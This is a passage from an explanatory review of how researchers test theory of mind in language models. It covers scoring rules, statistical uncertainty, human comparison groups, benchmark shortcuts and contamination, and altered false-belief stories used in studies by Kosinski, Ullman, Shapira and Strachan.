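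The order of the options mattered more for some models than for others. Google's PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question ended "true or false?" and 47% of the time when it ended "false or true?" GPT-4's answers did not shift. Another Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement and scored exactly 50%, because half of the statements Street and colleagues had written were true.

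Most large tests now use multiple choice. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, argue that marking open answers by hand costs too much for a test with thousands of items, and that different markers may apply different standards. They wrote 2,860 questions from scratch, covering eight kinds of task. Because many models tend to pick particular option letters, they shuffled the options five times and took the answer each model chose most often. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, also used five orders but averaged the accuracy across them. A model that answers a question correctly in three of the five orders gets full credit in *ToMBench* and 60% in *CogToM*. Averaging seems better for judging how far to rely on a single answer.

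Multiple choice cannot show whether a model would have thought of the right answer by itself. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore followed each question about Sally with "Why?" and had two raters score the explanation out of two. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, James Strachan and colleagues also let models and people answer in their own words. Five people marked the answers, and a second person re-marked a fifth of each test. The two markers initially agreed on more than 95% of those answers, which suggests that open answers to such stories are not especially hard to mark. However, marking them takes more labour than scoring multiple choice.

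### Recording the version and repeating the run

Companies change their models, sometimes without changing the name users see, so a tester should record the exact version and the dates of the test. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists "gpt-5-2025-08-07" rather than "GPT-5" and reports that the data were collected between August and October 2025. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 through the ordinary chat website in April 2023, and they added Meta's LLaMA2 partly because other researchers could obtain the same model later.

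The tester also has to decide when to start a new conversation. Kosinski reset the model after every answer. Strachan and colleagues gave all the stories of one test in a single chat, as one would with a person, and repeated this in 15 separate chats. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the earlier irony stories than on the later ones, so it may have learned during the chat what kind of answer was wanted. Starting a new conversation for each story avoids this.

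Repeated runs show how consistently a model gives the same answer. Kosinski scored the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model output its most probable words. For some stories he also collected 1,000 completions of each prompt at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 gave the right answer about Sam every time in the false-belief version. In the version where she looks into the bag before reading the label, it wrongly said "chocolate" 11.5% of the time. It passed both versions at temperature zero, so a single run would not have shown the difference.

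Because a model keeps no memory between runs, researchers can also give it the same story repeatedly, adding one sentence each time. This would not work with a child, who would remember the earlier attempts. After the first sentence, which says only that the bag is full of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction moved towards "chocolate" as the story introduced the misleading label, and became certain after the sentence stating that Sam had not looked inside.

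### What counts as a pass

To solve one of Kosinski's tasks, a model had to answer two prompts correctly, one about the facts and one about the belief, in each of the eight versions. That makes 16 answers, and one mistake meant failing the task. A model choosing at random between two answers to each prompt would solve, on average, one task in 65,536.

Under this rule, small differences in accuracy become large differences in score. If a model has the same probability *p* of getting each answer right, and the answers are independent, it solves a share *p*¹⁶ of the tasks. GPT-4's 75% then implies

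*p* = 0.75^(1/16) ≈ 0.982,

or about 98% of answers correct. The same calculation gives about 90% for davinci-003, which solved 20% of the tasks. A gap of 55 points between the two models could therefore come from a gap of only 8 points in the accuracy of their individual answers.

However, answers about the same story are probably not independent. GPT-4 failed ten tasks. Its accuracy across all answers was 98.4% if it made one mistake in each failed task, and 75% if it got every answer in those tasks wrong. The pass rate alone doesn't show where in this range its accuracy fell, so testers should also report the accuracy of individual answers.

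Kosinski's strict rule is still a sensible one. If a model gives the right answer when Sam is mistaken but also calls her mistaken after she has looked in the bag, it isn't following what she knows. BigToM has a milder version of the rule, under which a model gets credit for a false-belief story only if it also passes the true-belief twin. These are GPT-4's results when it got no worked example and the story did not spell out Noor's original belief:

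| Question | True-belief story right | False-belief story right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Noor believe, given what she saw? | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| What will Noor do, given what she saw? | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| What does Noor believe, given what she did? | 86% | 53% | 40% |

The last row shows why it helps to score the stories in pairs. GPT-4 got both stories wrong in only about 1% of pairs (100 − 86 − 53 + 40). In the remaining 59% it got exactly one right, which means it gave the same answer to both, since there were only two possible answers and the right one differed between the twins. So in more than half the pairs, what Noor did had no effect on GPT-4's answer about what she believed. One worked example raised the share of pairs with both right from 40% to 53%. People found this question hard too, scoring 82% on the true-belief stories and 72% on the false-belief ones,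 perhaps because Noor might have noticed the swap without the story mentioning it.

Chen and colleagues scored the same data both ways. When each question counted separately, people averaged 85.4% and the best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3%, a gap of 10.1 points. When one wrong answer failed the whole story, the gap grew to 16.2 points. People's average also fell, by 13.6 points, so it is unfair to compare a model scored by the strict rule with people scored by the lenient one.

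### How certain the score is

With 1,000 completions of one prompt, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, but it applies only to GPT-4's answers to that prompt. To estimate how well GPT-4 would do on other stories of the same kind, the tester needs enough different stories, and repeating a prompt can't make up for having too few.

Kosinski gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84% for GPT-4's score, which is about what 60 successes in 80 tasks would produce. He had only 40 tasks, and a standard interval for 30 successes in 40 is about 60% to 86%. His comparison of the two types of task also seems to count twice as many tasks as he had. GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. He reports a *p*-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 1% of the time if the two types were equally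 hard. But there were only 20 tasks of each type, and the same test on 18 and 12 successes gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. We therefore can't be confident that unexpected transfer was harder for GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4 and davinci-003, which solved 30 and 8 tasks respectively, is much too large for this to matter.

Repeated sessions with one model also differ from a sample of independent test-takers. Strachan and colleagues compared 15 GPT-4 chats with about 50 people on each test. The people's scores varied because they differed in ability and attention, while the chats varied because one model was choosing its words partly at random. The comparison can still show that this version of GPT-4 scores higher than the average person on these stories.

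### Choosing the people to compare with

The match between GPT-4 and six-year-olds is loose at best. Kosinski took his figures for children from the 178 studies that Wellman and colleagues had pooled. Children in those studies did not have to get 16 answers right to pass, and he notes that his scoring was stricter than theirs, so in that respect the comparison understates GPT-4's performance. But the growth in odds that Wellman and colleagues report would put the average six-year-old above 90%.

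Testing people on the same stories is better, but has its own problems. Van Duijn and colleagues gave Sally-Anne stories to 37 children aged 7 and 8, who averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order story and 0.23 on the second-order one. Most children that age can pass the first-order task, but these children had to read the story on a screen and type their answers, and two of the three points were for explaining why. A child who correctly said where Sally would look but didn't explain why scored 0.33.

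Several models beat the children on the first-order story, but partly because they were better at reading and typing. In a more informative test, the researchers rewrote the stories to see whether the models' scores held up. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored below the children on completely new second-order stories. Rewriting the Strange Stories, which contain non-literal remarks, made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. Van Dijk suggests that books and online forums contain plenty of irony and white lies, but fewer examples of reasoning about who saw what. On a third test, which used two longer stories with several layers of belief, only GPT-4 clearly outscored a group of 9- and 10-year-olds.

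Street and colleagues collected by far the largest human baseline, with 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. They wrote seven stories and tested inferences up to what they call the sixth order. They count the reader's own belief as a layer, so an ordinary false-belief question is second order on their scale. Overall, GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements about mental states correctly and people 90%. At the sixth order, GPT-4 got 93% and people 82%. Street and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at that order, but they found no statistically significant difference there. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people got 98% and GPT-4 82%.

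Each person in this study judged only one statement, and Street and colleagues took the majority's verdict as the human answer because a model gives one answer to each statement. A statement that 70% of people judged correctly therefore counts as correct. The human score of 90% is based on these majority verdicts, and a typical adult working alone would probably score lower. If so, the reported scores understate how well GPT-4, which the team tested in January 2024, compared with individual people.

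Online volunteers may also use a chatbot to answer. Strachan and colleagues excluded 13 people who seemed to have used one or whose replies did not answer the question.

### Testing more than false beliefs

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that false-belief stories and OpenAI's GPT models have dominated this research. Strachan and colleagues aimed for wider coverage with a main battery of false-belief stories, the Strange Stories, irony, hints (working out what someone wants from an indirect remark) and faux pas, which 250 people took. They also wrote new stories for the four tests that were already public.

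People and models both made almost no errors on the false-belief test, so it could not separate them. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories. It did no worse on the new stories than on the published ones. It did worse than people only on faux pas.

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The answer scored as correct is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. Only 2 of 349 responses from the GPT models said that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 might be unable to work out what Lisa knew, it might identify both possibilities but not which was more likely, or it might identify the more likely one but not commit to it.

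They then asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly for every story. That result fits the third explanation, but the speaker never knows in a faux pas story, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would also have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore wrote stories with three alternative endings. In one story, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He used to be an awkward boy who wrote poetry, but he is now much more confident. Amanda either says she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she hasn't recognised him, the last suggests that she has, and the question about the bar suggests neither.

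GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction for both informative endings. For the neutral ending, it answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 responses. LLaMA2, which had scored higher than people on the original test, did not distinguish the neutral ending from the one where Amanda clearly recognises Michael. Whether GPT-4's original answers were mistakes is debatable, because the curtain story never states what Lisa knew. They were marked wrong because a correct answer required settling on the most likely interpretation, as people usually do.

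### Which tasks are now easy

Tong and colleagues' CogToM, published in January 2026, gives the broadest recent picture. It tested 22 models on 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task, in Chinese and English. Models from 2023 such as LLaMA2 averaged about 45–55%, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, passed 80%. On kinds of task that earlier tests had used, the items cluster at 90–100% accuracy even when the weaker models are included, so they can no longer distinguish between good models. The tasks that Tong and colleagues added are much harder.

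| What the model has to judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| What people want when they have several desires | about 95%, average of all models |
| What someone feels but hides | 96%, GPT-5.1 |
| Whether someone knows something, given what they could see | 62%, GPT-5.1 |
| Which food someone else prefers | about 60%, average of all models |
| What someone perceives from their own position | about 20%, median across models |

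Each question had four options, so a score of 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The human experts who checked these perception questions agreed on every answer. Children usually understand hidden emotions last, but some models did better on questions about hidden emotions than on questions about food preferences or what someone could know from looking. Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably simulate ToM by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have.

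The scores alone don't establish that. The models had to reply immediately with a single letter, and working through the steps should help with a puzzle about what somebody can see from the other side of a room. Chen and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made little difference on their test, but they used models from 2023, before companies began training models specifically to reason before answering. CogToM's low scores on perception may therefore partly reflect the answer format.

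GPT-5.1's own results are also harder to interpret because it generated most of the stories. When its answer differed from the human annotators', an expert reviewed the item and then revised or discarded it. This is a reasonable way to find badly written questions, but it may also have removed some sound questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong.

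## How a model can pass without tracking beliefs

The best models now answer the older kinds of false-belief question almost perfectly. They may be working out what the characters believe, or they may be using an easier method, which researchers call a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut goes wrong when the shortcut and the character's belief give different answers, so a tester who can guess the shortcut can write a story that exposes it.

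### Remembering the story, or the type of story

A model's training data may have included the test story and its answer, which researchers call contamination. Testers usually guard against this by writing new stories, as Kosinski did. Those who reuse published stories can check for signs that a model was trained on them. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test built from the stories in BigToM and another collection, OpenToM, describes two such checks. In one, testers ask a model to produce an example from the named collection, with its answer. In the other, they give it the first sentence of a story and ask for the next. Neither check found direct contamination.

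That is only mildly reassuring, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examines general-knowledge tests, finds that paraphrasing the questions controls for word-for-word memory, but that only new material exposes more diffuse kinds. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) points out that contamination is almost impossible to detect in closed models, whose makers do not publish the training data.

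How often a model has seen an answer also matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested this by inserting the answers to questions from seven general benchmarks into a model's training data, between 4 and 144 times each. More repetitions had a larger effect on accuracy, but the effect could fade as training continued. A story that appeared once in an obscure appendix is therefore less of a worry than the Sally and Anne story, which people have been writing about in textbooks and on websites for forty years.

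A new story may still be of a familiar type. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes having seen the test items from having seen many tasks like them. Someone who has met three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 they may just recognise the pattern. In false-belief stories, the pattern is that somebody leaves, somebody else moves an object, and the right answer is where the object was originally. Changing the names and objects doesn't change this pattern. A true-belief control, in which the usual answer is wrong, can test whether a model is relying on it.

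### How much the controls catch

Suppose a tester adds three controls to the Sally-Anne story. In the first, Sally watches the move. In the second, she looks into the box when she comes back. In the third, a friend tells her what Anne did. Sally will look in the basket in the original story and in the box in all three controls. The table shows the share of answers that four simple methods would get right.

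| Method | False-belief story alone | With the first control | With all three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first place | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Always name the place where the marble is now | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Name the place where Sally last saw the marble | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that always names the first place scores 100% on false-belief stories alone. Adding one control to each story lowers its score to 50%, the same as guessing, and adding three lowers it to 25%. However, "box" is the right answer to every control, so adding controls raises the score of a model that ignores Sally and reports where the marble is. With three controls, that model gets 75% of the answers right while failing every false-belief story. If all four answers have to be right, as under Kosinski's strict rule, a model that guesses at random between the two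 places passes once in 16 attempts on average, and the other two models never pass. Testers can also report the false-belief and true-belief scores separately.

The controls should differ in how Sally learns the truth. A model using the third method, which is to answer with the place where Sally last saw the object, still passes the control in which she watches the move. It fails only when a friend tells her about the move.

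### Likely places and suggestive words

A model can also get the right answer from general knowledge. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. The tester can check for this by reversing the story, so that Anne puts the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen. A model that relies on where forks usually are will still answer "kitchen", which is now wrong. Kosinski made the same kind of check by swapping popcorn and chocolate.

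A model can also use the order of the sentences to answer correctly, if it tends to name whichever place came first or last. Trott and colleagues used 12 scenarios with 16 versions of each. The versions varied whether the character was present when the object was moved, which place was mentioned first, which was mentioned most recently, and whether the final sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or that he looks for it. Every story mentioned each place twice. Only 14 of 41 open-weight models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had been present. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not much better than guessing, and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. These models were small by current standards and had to complete a sentence without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

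Single words can also suggest an answer, as "yet" and "confusingly" may have done in the story about the mislabelled hard drive. Trott and colleagues found that models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the last sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it described John looking for the book. People showed the same effect, and its size was well within the range found in the models. Sensitivity to such words is therefore not evidence that a model lacks ToM, but it can distort a score. A tester should use the same wording in the false-belief and true-belief versions, or delete the suggestive word and see whether the answer changes.

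### Rules about what people do

"People look for things where they last saw them" is a much better rule than "name the first place". It works with any names and objects, whichever way the object is moved, and whether or not Sally watches. It also depends on what Sally saw rather than what she believes, which raises a problem that researchers on animal minds have argued about for decades.

A low-ranking chimpanzee that takes food only when a dominant one did not see where it was hidden may understand that its rival doesn't know about the food. Or it may have learned that dominant chimpanzees go after food they were facing when it was hidden. In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes raised this kind of objection to the evidence for ToM in primates, and Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk developed it a few years later. They pointed out that an animal can work out what another sees or knows only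 from what it can observe, such as where the other was and which way it was facing. The animal could use those same observations to predict behaviour directly, without thinking about minds.

Heyes proposed a test to avoid this problem. An animal would first wear two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that differ on the outside only in colour, and then meet others wearing them. Since it would never have watched anyone behave in such goggles, it would have to draw on its own experience of seeing or not seeing, rather than on a rule learned from observing others. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a related experiment, in which apes learned for themselves whether an unfamiliar barrier was opaque or see-through up close. The apes then watched a person hide behind it while somebody moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the person to search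 in the old place. A sceptic can still reply that these apes had learned what can't be done from behind the barrier, without considering what the person saw.

A comparable story for a language model might describe an invented material that hides anything red, followed by a question about what someone looking through it will expect to find. The model couldn't have learned a rule about how people behave around that material. But it would have to understand the material, so a wrong answer might reflect poor reasoning about physics.

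Any adequate theory of minds would include the rule that people look for something where they last saw it, so the rule is hardly a rival to ToM. The question is whether a model has a collection of such rules or something that connects them. In the 1990s the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested that an animal reads minds, and not just behaviour, if it sorts many different observations into one intermediate state and uses that state to make many different predictions. Suppose Sally can come to think that the marble is in the basket in five ways, such as seeing it, hearing about it or reading a label. Suppose this belief affects six things, such as where she looks, what she tells Anne and whether the empty basket surprises her. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes 5 × 6 = 30 rules, while linking each cause to the belief and the belief to each effect takes 5 + 6 = 11. Adding a text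 message as another cause would take six more rules in the first system and one more in the second.

If a model represents what Sally believes, getting better at one question about her belief should also help it answer other questions about that belief. Testers can look for this effect.

### Stories made from templates

Shortcuts of this kind were a problem before chatbots existed. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) used templates to generate thousands of simple stories about Sally, Anne and some milk, then trained and tested four small neural networks on them. Each of the three story types had four questions, and every answer was either the milk's first location or its second.

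| Question | Sally sees the move | Sally is away | Sally returns after Anne has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | first | first | first |
| Where is it really? | second | second | second |
| Where will Sally look for it? | second | first | second |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | second | first | first |

In the last type of story, all the containers are transparent, so Sally sees the milk when she returns, but Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it.

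A system could take a shortcut through the cases in the table by ignoring what happens to Sally and always giving the most common answer to each question, which is "first" for the beginning, "second" for reality, "second" for where Sally will look and "first" for what Anne thinks. This gets 10 of the 12 cases (83%) right. One of the networks, which stored the sentences and learned which ones to consult, averaged 82% on stories that each combined several episodes. Its two worst results, 17% and 43%, were on the two cases that the shortcut gets wrong.

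All four networks scored 100% when each story had one episode. With several episodes they scored between 82% and 94%, and adding irrelevant sentences at random lowered the scores to between 77% and 89%. For the network that stored sentences, reducing the memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised the score on the hardest question, where Sally will look when she is mistaken, from 5% to 97.5%. This change taught the network nothing about beliefs. The smaller memory held at most two episodes, so the network had fewer to mix up.

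The next year Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel showed that regularities in these stories let a system score well without tracking beliefs. They built a new dataset, ToMi, which varied the sentence order more and added distracting remarks, such as a mention of one character's love of plums in a story about a pair of jeans. ToMi became one of the most widely used tests of language models, but its stories were still made from templates.

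Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts in ToMi and seven newer datasets. They showed a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest rules that might predict the answers. They wrote each rule as a short program and tested it on other questions. A dataset failed if any rule beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how much surface features, such as the length of an answer option, reveal about which option is right. Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts.

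| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM (beliefs nested up to four deep) | Name the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM (stories chosen to be hard for models) | Name the only room in the story, or the last container it mentions | 87% |
| FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) | Say that a person knows something if their name appears in a short extract; reject any option saying that the text "does not provide" the information | 86% of the questions these rules cover |
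| ToMi | Name the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it asks about the beginning | 75% |

The rule for ToMi is less damaging than it looks, because the 75% mainly shows that ToMi's overall score mixes questions about beliefs with control questions about where something really is or was at the beginning.

The Hi-ToM rule is more interesting because it takes some account of what a character could know. If the question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks the tangerine is, Oliver cannot know about anything that happened after he left. But the rule ignores Chloe and Lily, so extra layers of belief don't make the question harder. It answers 99% of questions with three or four layers correctly.

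The four datasets without known shortcuts were OpenToM, a set of conversations called ToMATO, and two video-based tests. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these may contain undiscovered shortcuts. They also found that questions about intentions were much less vulnerable to shortcuts than questions that only require tracking who saw what.

### Learning the published failures

When researchers publish stories that models get wrong, the stories and the right answers can spread through papers, news articles and online discussions, and later models can learn from them. Scores can then rise even if the models still work in the same way. Hu and colleagues warn of this "training away", which can also make a single product appear to improve over time if the company trains it on users' questions. New stories help only briefly, because the company may receive those too once somebody tests its model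 on them.

Hu and colleagues give no measured case of scores rising because models remembered published test stories, and rising scores could also mean that models have improved. Researchers could separate these explanations by writing a large set of stories, publishing a random half and testing later open-weight models on both halves. If scores rose more on the published half, that would point to memory. An equal rise would rule out memory of those particular stories, but not practice on stories of the same type.

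### Training models on the tests

Some researchers have deliberately trained models on theory of mind stories, then tested how far the improvement extends. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. They used two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to right answers. In supervised training, the model is given only the question and the right answer.

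The training questions had at most three layers of belief. On new questions with four layers, the smallest model's score rose from 24% to 86% with reinforcement learning and to 88% with supervised training. GPT-4o, which is far larger and had no such training, scored 46%. The largest of the trained models also improved on ToMi, which they had not trained on, and on ExploreToM stories that a language model had rewritten in more natural prose.

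The smaller models achieved this with less and less reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 41% to 79% on Hi-ToM while its replies became 88% shorter, and the smallest models often just repeated the answer. The 7-billion-parameter models kept reasoning at length. Their written steps evidently contained something useful, because GPT-4o-mini's score on the four-layer questions rose from 31% to 77% when Lu and colleagues gave it one of these models' reasoning with the conclusion removed.

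Lu and colleagues suggest that models may be able to solve these tests without explicitly simulating mental states. Supervised training worked as well as reinforcement learning, which shows that models do not need to write out their reasoning, but they could still be tracking beliefs internally. Adults, too, can say where Sally will look without going through the steps. The strongest reason to suspect a shortcut is that Zhong and colleagues later found shortcuts in every dataset that Lu and colleagues used.

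*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) found more direct signs of a shortcut after training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. Before training, the model did worse on Hi-ToM questions with more layers of belief, as people do, scoring 66% with one layer and 34% with four. After training on questions with one to three layers, it scored 73% with one layer and 94% with four, although it had never seen four-layer questions. Another copy, trained only on four-layer questions, dropped from 66% to 35% on one-layer questions. The rule about when the first-named person left would explain why the trained model did best on the questions that should have been hardest.

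The researchers also tested whether learning to answer one type of question helps a model answer another about what the same people know. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised the model's score on those from 27% to 92%. But when it had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, in the same kind of conversation, its score went from 43% to 41%. A model that had learned to work out who knows what should have improved on both, unless the difficulty was in producing a list. Training on seven different combinations of data also made almost no difference on OpenToM, where the untrained model scored 59% and the trained ones scored between 57% and 62%.

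Zhong and colleagues got more encouraging results by training on data in which they had found no shortcuts. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained on OpenToM.

| Tested on | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenToM questions | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| OpenToM stories moved to a hospital, museum or airport | 46% | 76% | 88% |
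| Second-order questions, after training on first-order ones only | 46% | 65% | 74% |
| ToMATO | 68% | 57% | 70% |
| ExploreToM | 62% | 64% | 71% |

The model kept almost all of its improvement from reinforcement learning when the stories moved to a new setting. This is the easiest kind of transfer, because GPT-5 had rewritten the stories while preserving their logic. Most of the improvement also carried over from first-order to second-order questions, which is harder to explain by memorisation of particular stories. Transfer to other datasets was much weaker. The model gained 43 points on OpenToM, but only 3 on ToMATO and 9 on ExploreToM. ExploreToM has shortcuts, so some of that gain may not reflect better tracking of beliefs.

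They also made small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The model trained with reinforcement learning got 89.1% of the original OpenToM questions right and 81.2% of the changed ones. Even if it never got both versions of a question wrong, it must have got both right in at least 89.1 + 81.2 − 100 = 70.3% of pairs. So it correctly changed its answer on at least 79% of the questions it had originally got right (70.3 / 89.1). The same calculation gives a minimum of 59% for the model trained with supervised learning.

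Training on ExploreToM instead had the opposite effect. The same model's score rose from 62% to between 94% and 96% on that dataset, whichever training method Zhong and colleagues used, but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. Supervised training now scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning with reasoning. A developer relying on those scores would have chosen the method that did worse on the cleaner data.

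Learning from similar stories therefore need not be shallow. The same Qwen model learned something narrow from one collection and something broader from another. How much a model learns may also depend on its size, but these experiments hardly test this because none of the trained models had more than about 7 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with no special ToM training and found that accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, the amount of training text made no significant difference.

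## Changing the stories to see whether the answers follow

A tester can also expose a shortcut by changing one detail of a well-known story so that the character is no longer mistaken. Suppose the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so a model that works from what she knows should change its answer to "popcorn", while one that only recognises the familiar story should still answer "chocolate". Altered stories resemble true-belief controls, but they are easier to get wrong because they keep features that usually go with a false belief, such as the wrong label or a character's absence.

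### Ullman's eight alterations

Early in 2023, Ullman changed two of Kosinski's stories and tested them on the version of GPT-3.5 that had done best on the originals. Like Kosinski, he used unfinished sentences, and he recorded the probability of each answer. In one sentence, the model had to fill in what Sam believes is in the bag. In the other, Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model had to fill in what she loves eating.

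| Change to the story | Sam believes the bag is full of | Sam loves eating |
|---|---|---|
| None | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% |
| The bag is transparent | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate 98%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 78%, popcorn 15% |
| A friend has told Sam that it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate 97%, popcorn 2% | chocolate 81%, popcorn 13% |
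| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate 87%, popcorn 10% | chocolate 63%, popcorn 35% |

GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer about Sam's belief whatever Ullman changed. Its answers about what she loves eating varied more. The popcorn answer rose from 14% to 58% when the bag was transparent, and to 35% when Sam had filled it herself. But GPT-3.5 had Sam believing the bag held chocolate and delighted about popcorn, which it would not have done if it had worked out her belief and used it for both answers.

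Ullman first reported that the transparent bag produced the wrong answer to both sentences. He later found that his text contained an accidental double space, which made "chocolate" the more probable food, at 53% to 39%. If an extra space can reverse an answer, a probability of 58% from one wording is weak evidence either way.

The version in which Sam cannot read has a different problem. She can't see inside the bag, so she has no reason to think it contains popcorn either. The right answer is that she doesn't know what is in it, but a model that has to finish the sentence with a food can't easily say so.

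In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and then John comes home. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John thought the cat was in the basket, and the same probability that he would look there. Ullman made four changes to the story, each of which should have made the box the right answer.

| Change to the story | Thinks the cat is in the old place | Will look in the old place |
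|---|---|---|
| Both containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| Both come home, and the question is about Mark | 99% | 54% |

The error in the last row is the hardest to excuse because Mark moved the cat himself, so the right answer requires no knowledge of glass or telephones. GPT-3.5 still predicted with near certainty that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, as though anyone who came back into the room must be mistaken. Its prediction of where he would look was much less certain.

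### The same changes to more stories

Results from eight altered stories and one model could be due to chance. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) made similar changes to all 40 of Kosinski's original stories where they could. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner.) One researcher wrote each altered story and another checked it. With the originals and some true-belief versions included, there were 183 test items, 110 on unexpected contents and 73 on unexpected transfer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about what the character thought and would do, and set the temperature to zero.

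GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the questions about the original transfer stories correctly. It scored 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and also 0% when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Guessing between two places would have given about 50%, so GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer to the original version. The 73 items cover five kinds of story, with about 15 items for each, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but this hardly affects the contrast between 97.5% and 0%.

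An older model, davinci-002, did much better on some of the altered stories. It scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with the object on top and 93.8% on questions about the person who had moved it. In all four kinds of altered transfer story, the right answer is where the object is now, so a model can answer correctly by ignoring the characters and reporting the object's location. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that later models had lost an ability. Davinci-002 was also worse than GPT-4 at the original false-belief stories, as we would expect if it often just reported the object's location.

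Shapira and colleagues also describe a failure that involves no new objects. Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. In the usual story, Natalie leaves before the ring is moved. ChatGPT answered as though she had left, saying she would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring.

They suggest two reasons for such errors. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as that a character who sees popcorn thinks it is popcorn, so a model trained on their writing may be biased towards surprising answers. Models trained to be cooperative may also treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character cannot read.

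Shapira and colleagues gave 15 models five other tests, and none did well on all the tests. One of Google's models correctly answered 96% of questions about the behaviour of animated triangles and circles. GPT-4 got 27% on a faux pas test, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The researchers conclude that a model that fails even one ToM task does not have ToM in general.

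### How much a failure should count

That conclusion follows only if anyone who has ToM would pass. Strachan and colleagues checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving 757 people altered stories of this kind. The GPT models did badly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. By Shapira and colleagues' rule, many of those people would lack ToM too. But the models still did significantly worse than people, as Hu and colleagues point out.

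It does weaken Ullman's argument that a few failures should outweigh a high average score. His example is a machine that answers 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. The machine seems to have memorised its answers, because the second problem only requires more multiplication, though many people who can multiply would get it wrong in their heads. The transparent bag story also requires more than theory of mind. The reader has to work out what Sam can see through the bag, so a wrong answer may come from a mistake in that step or from a failure of theory of mind.

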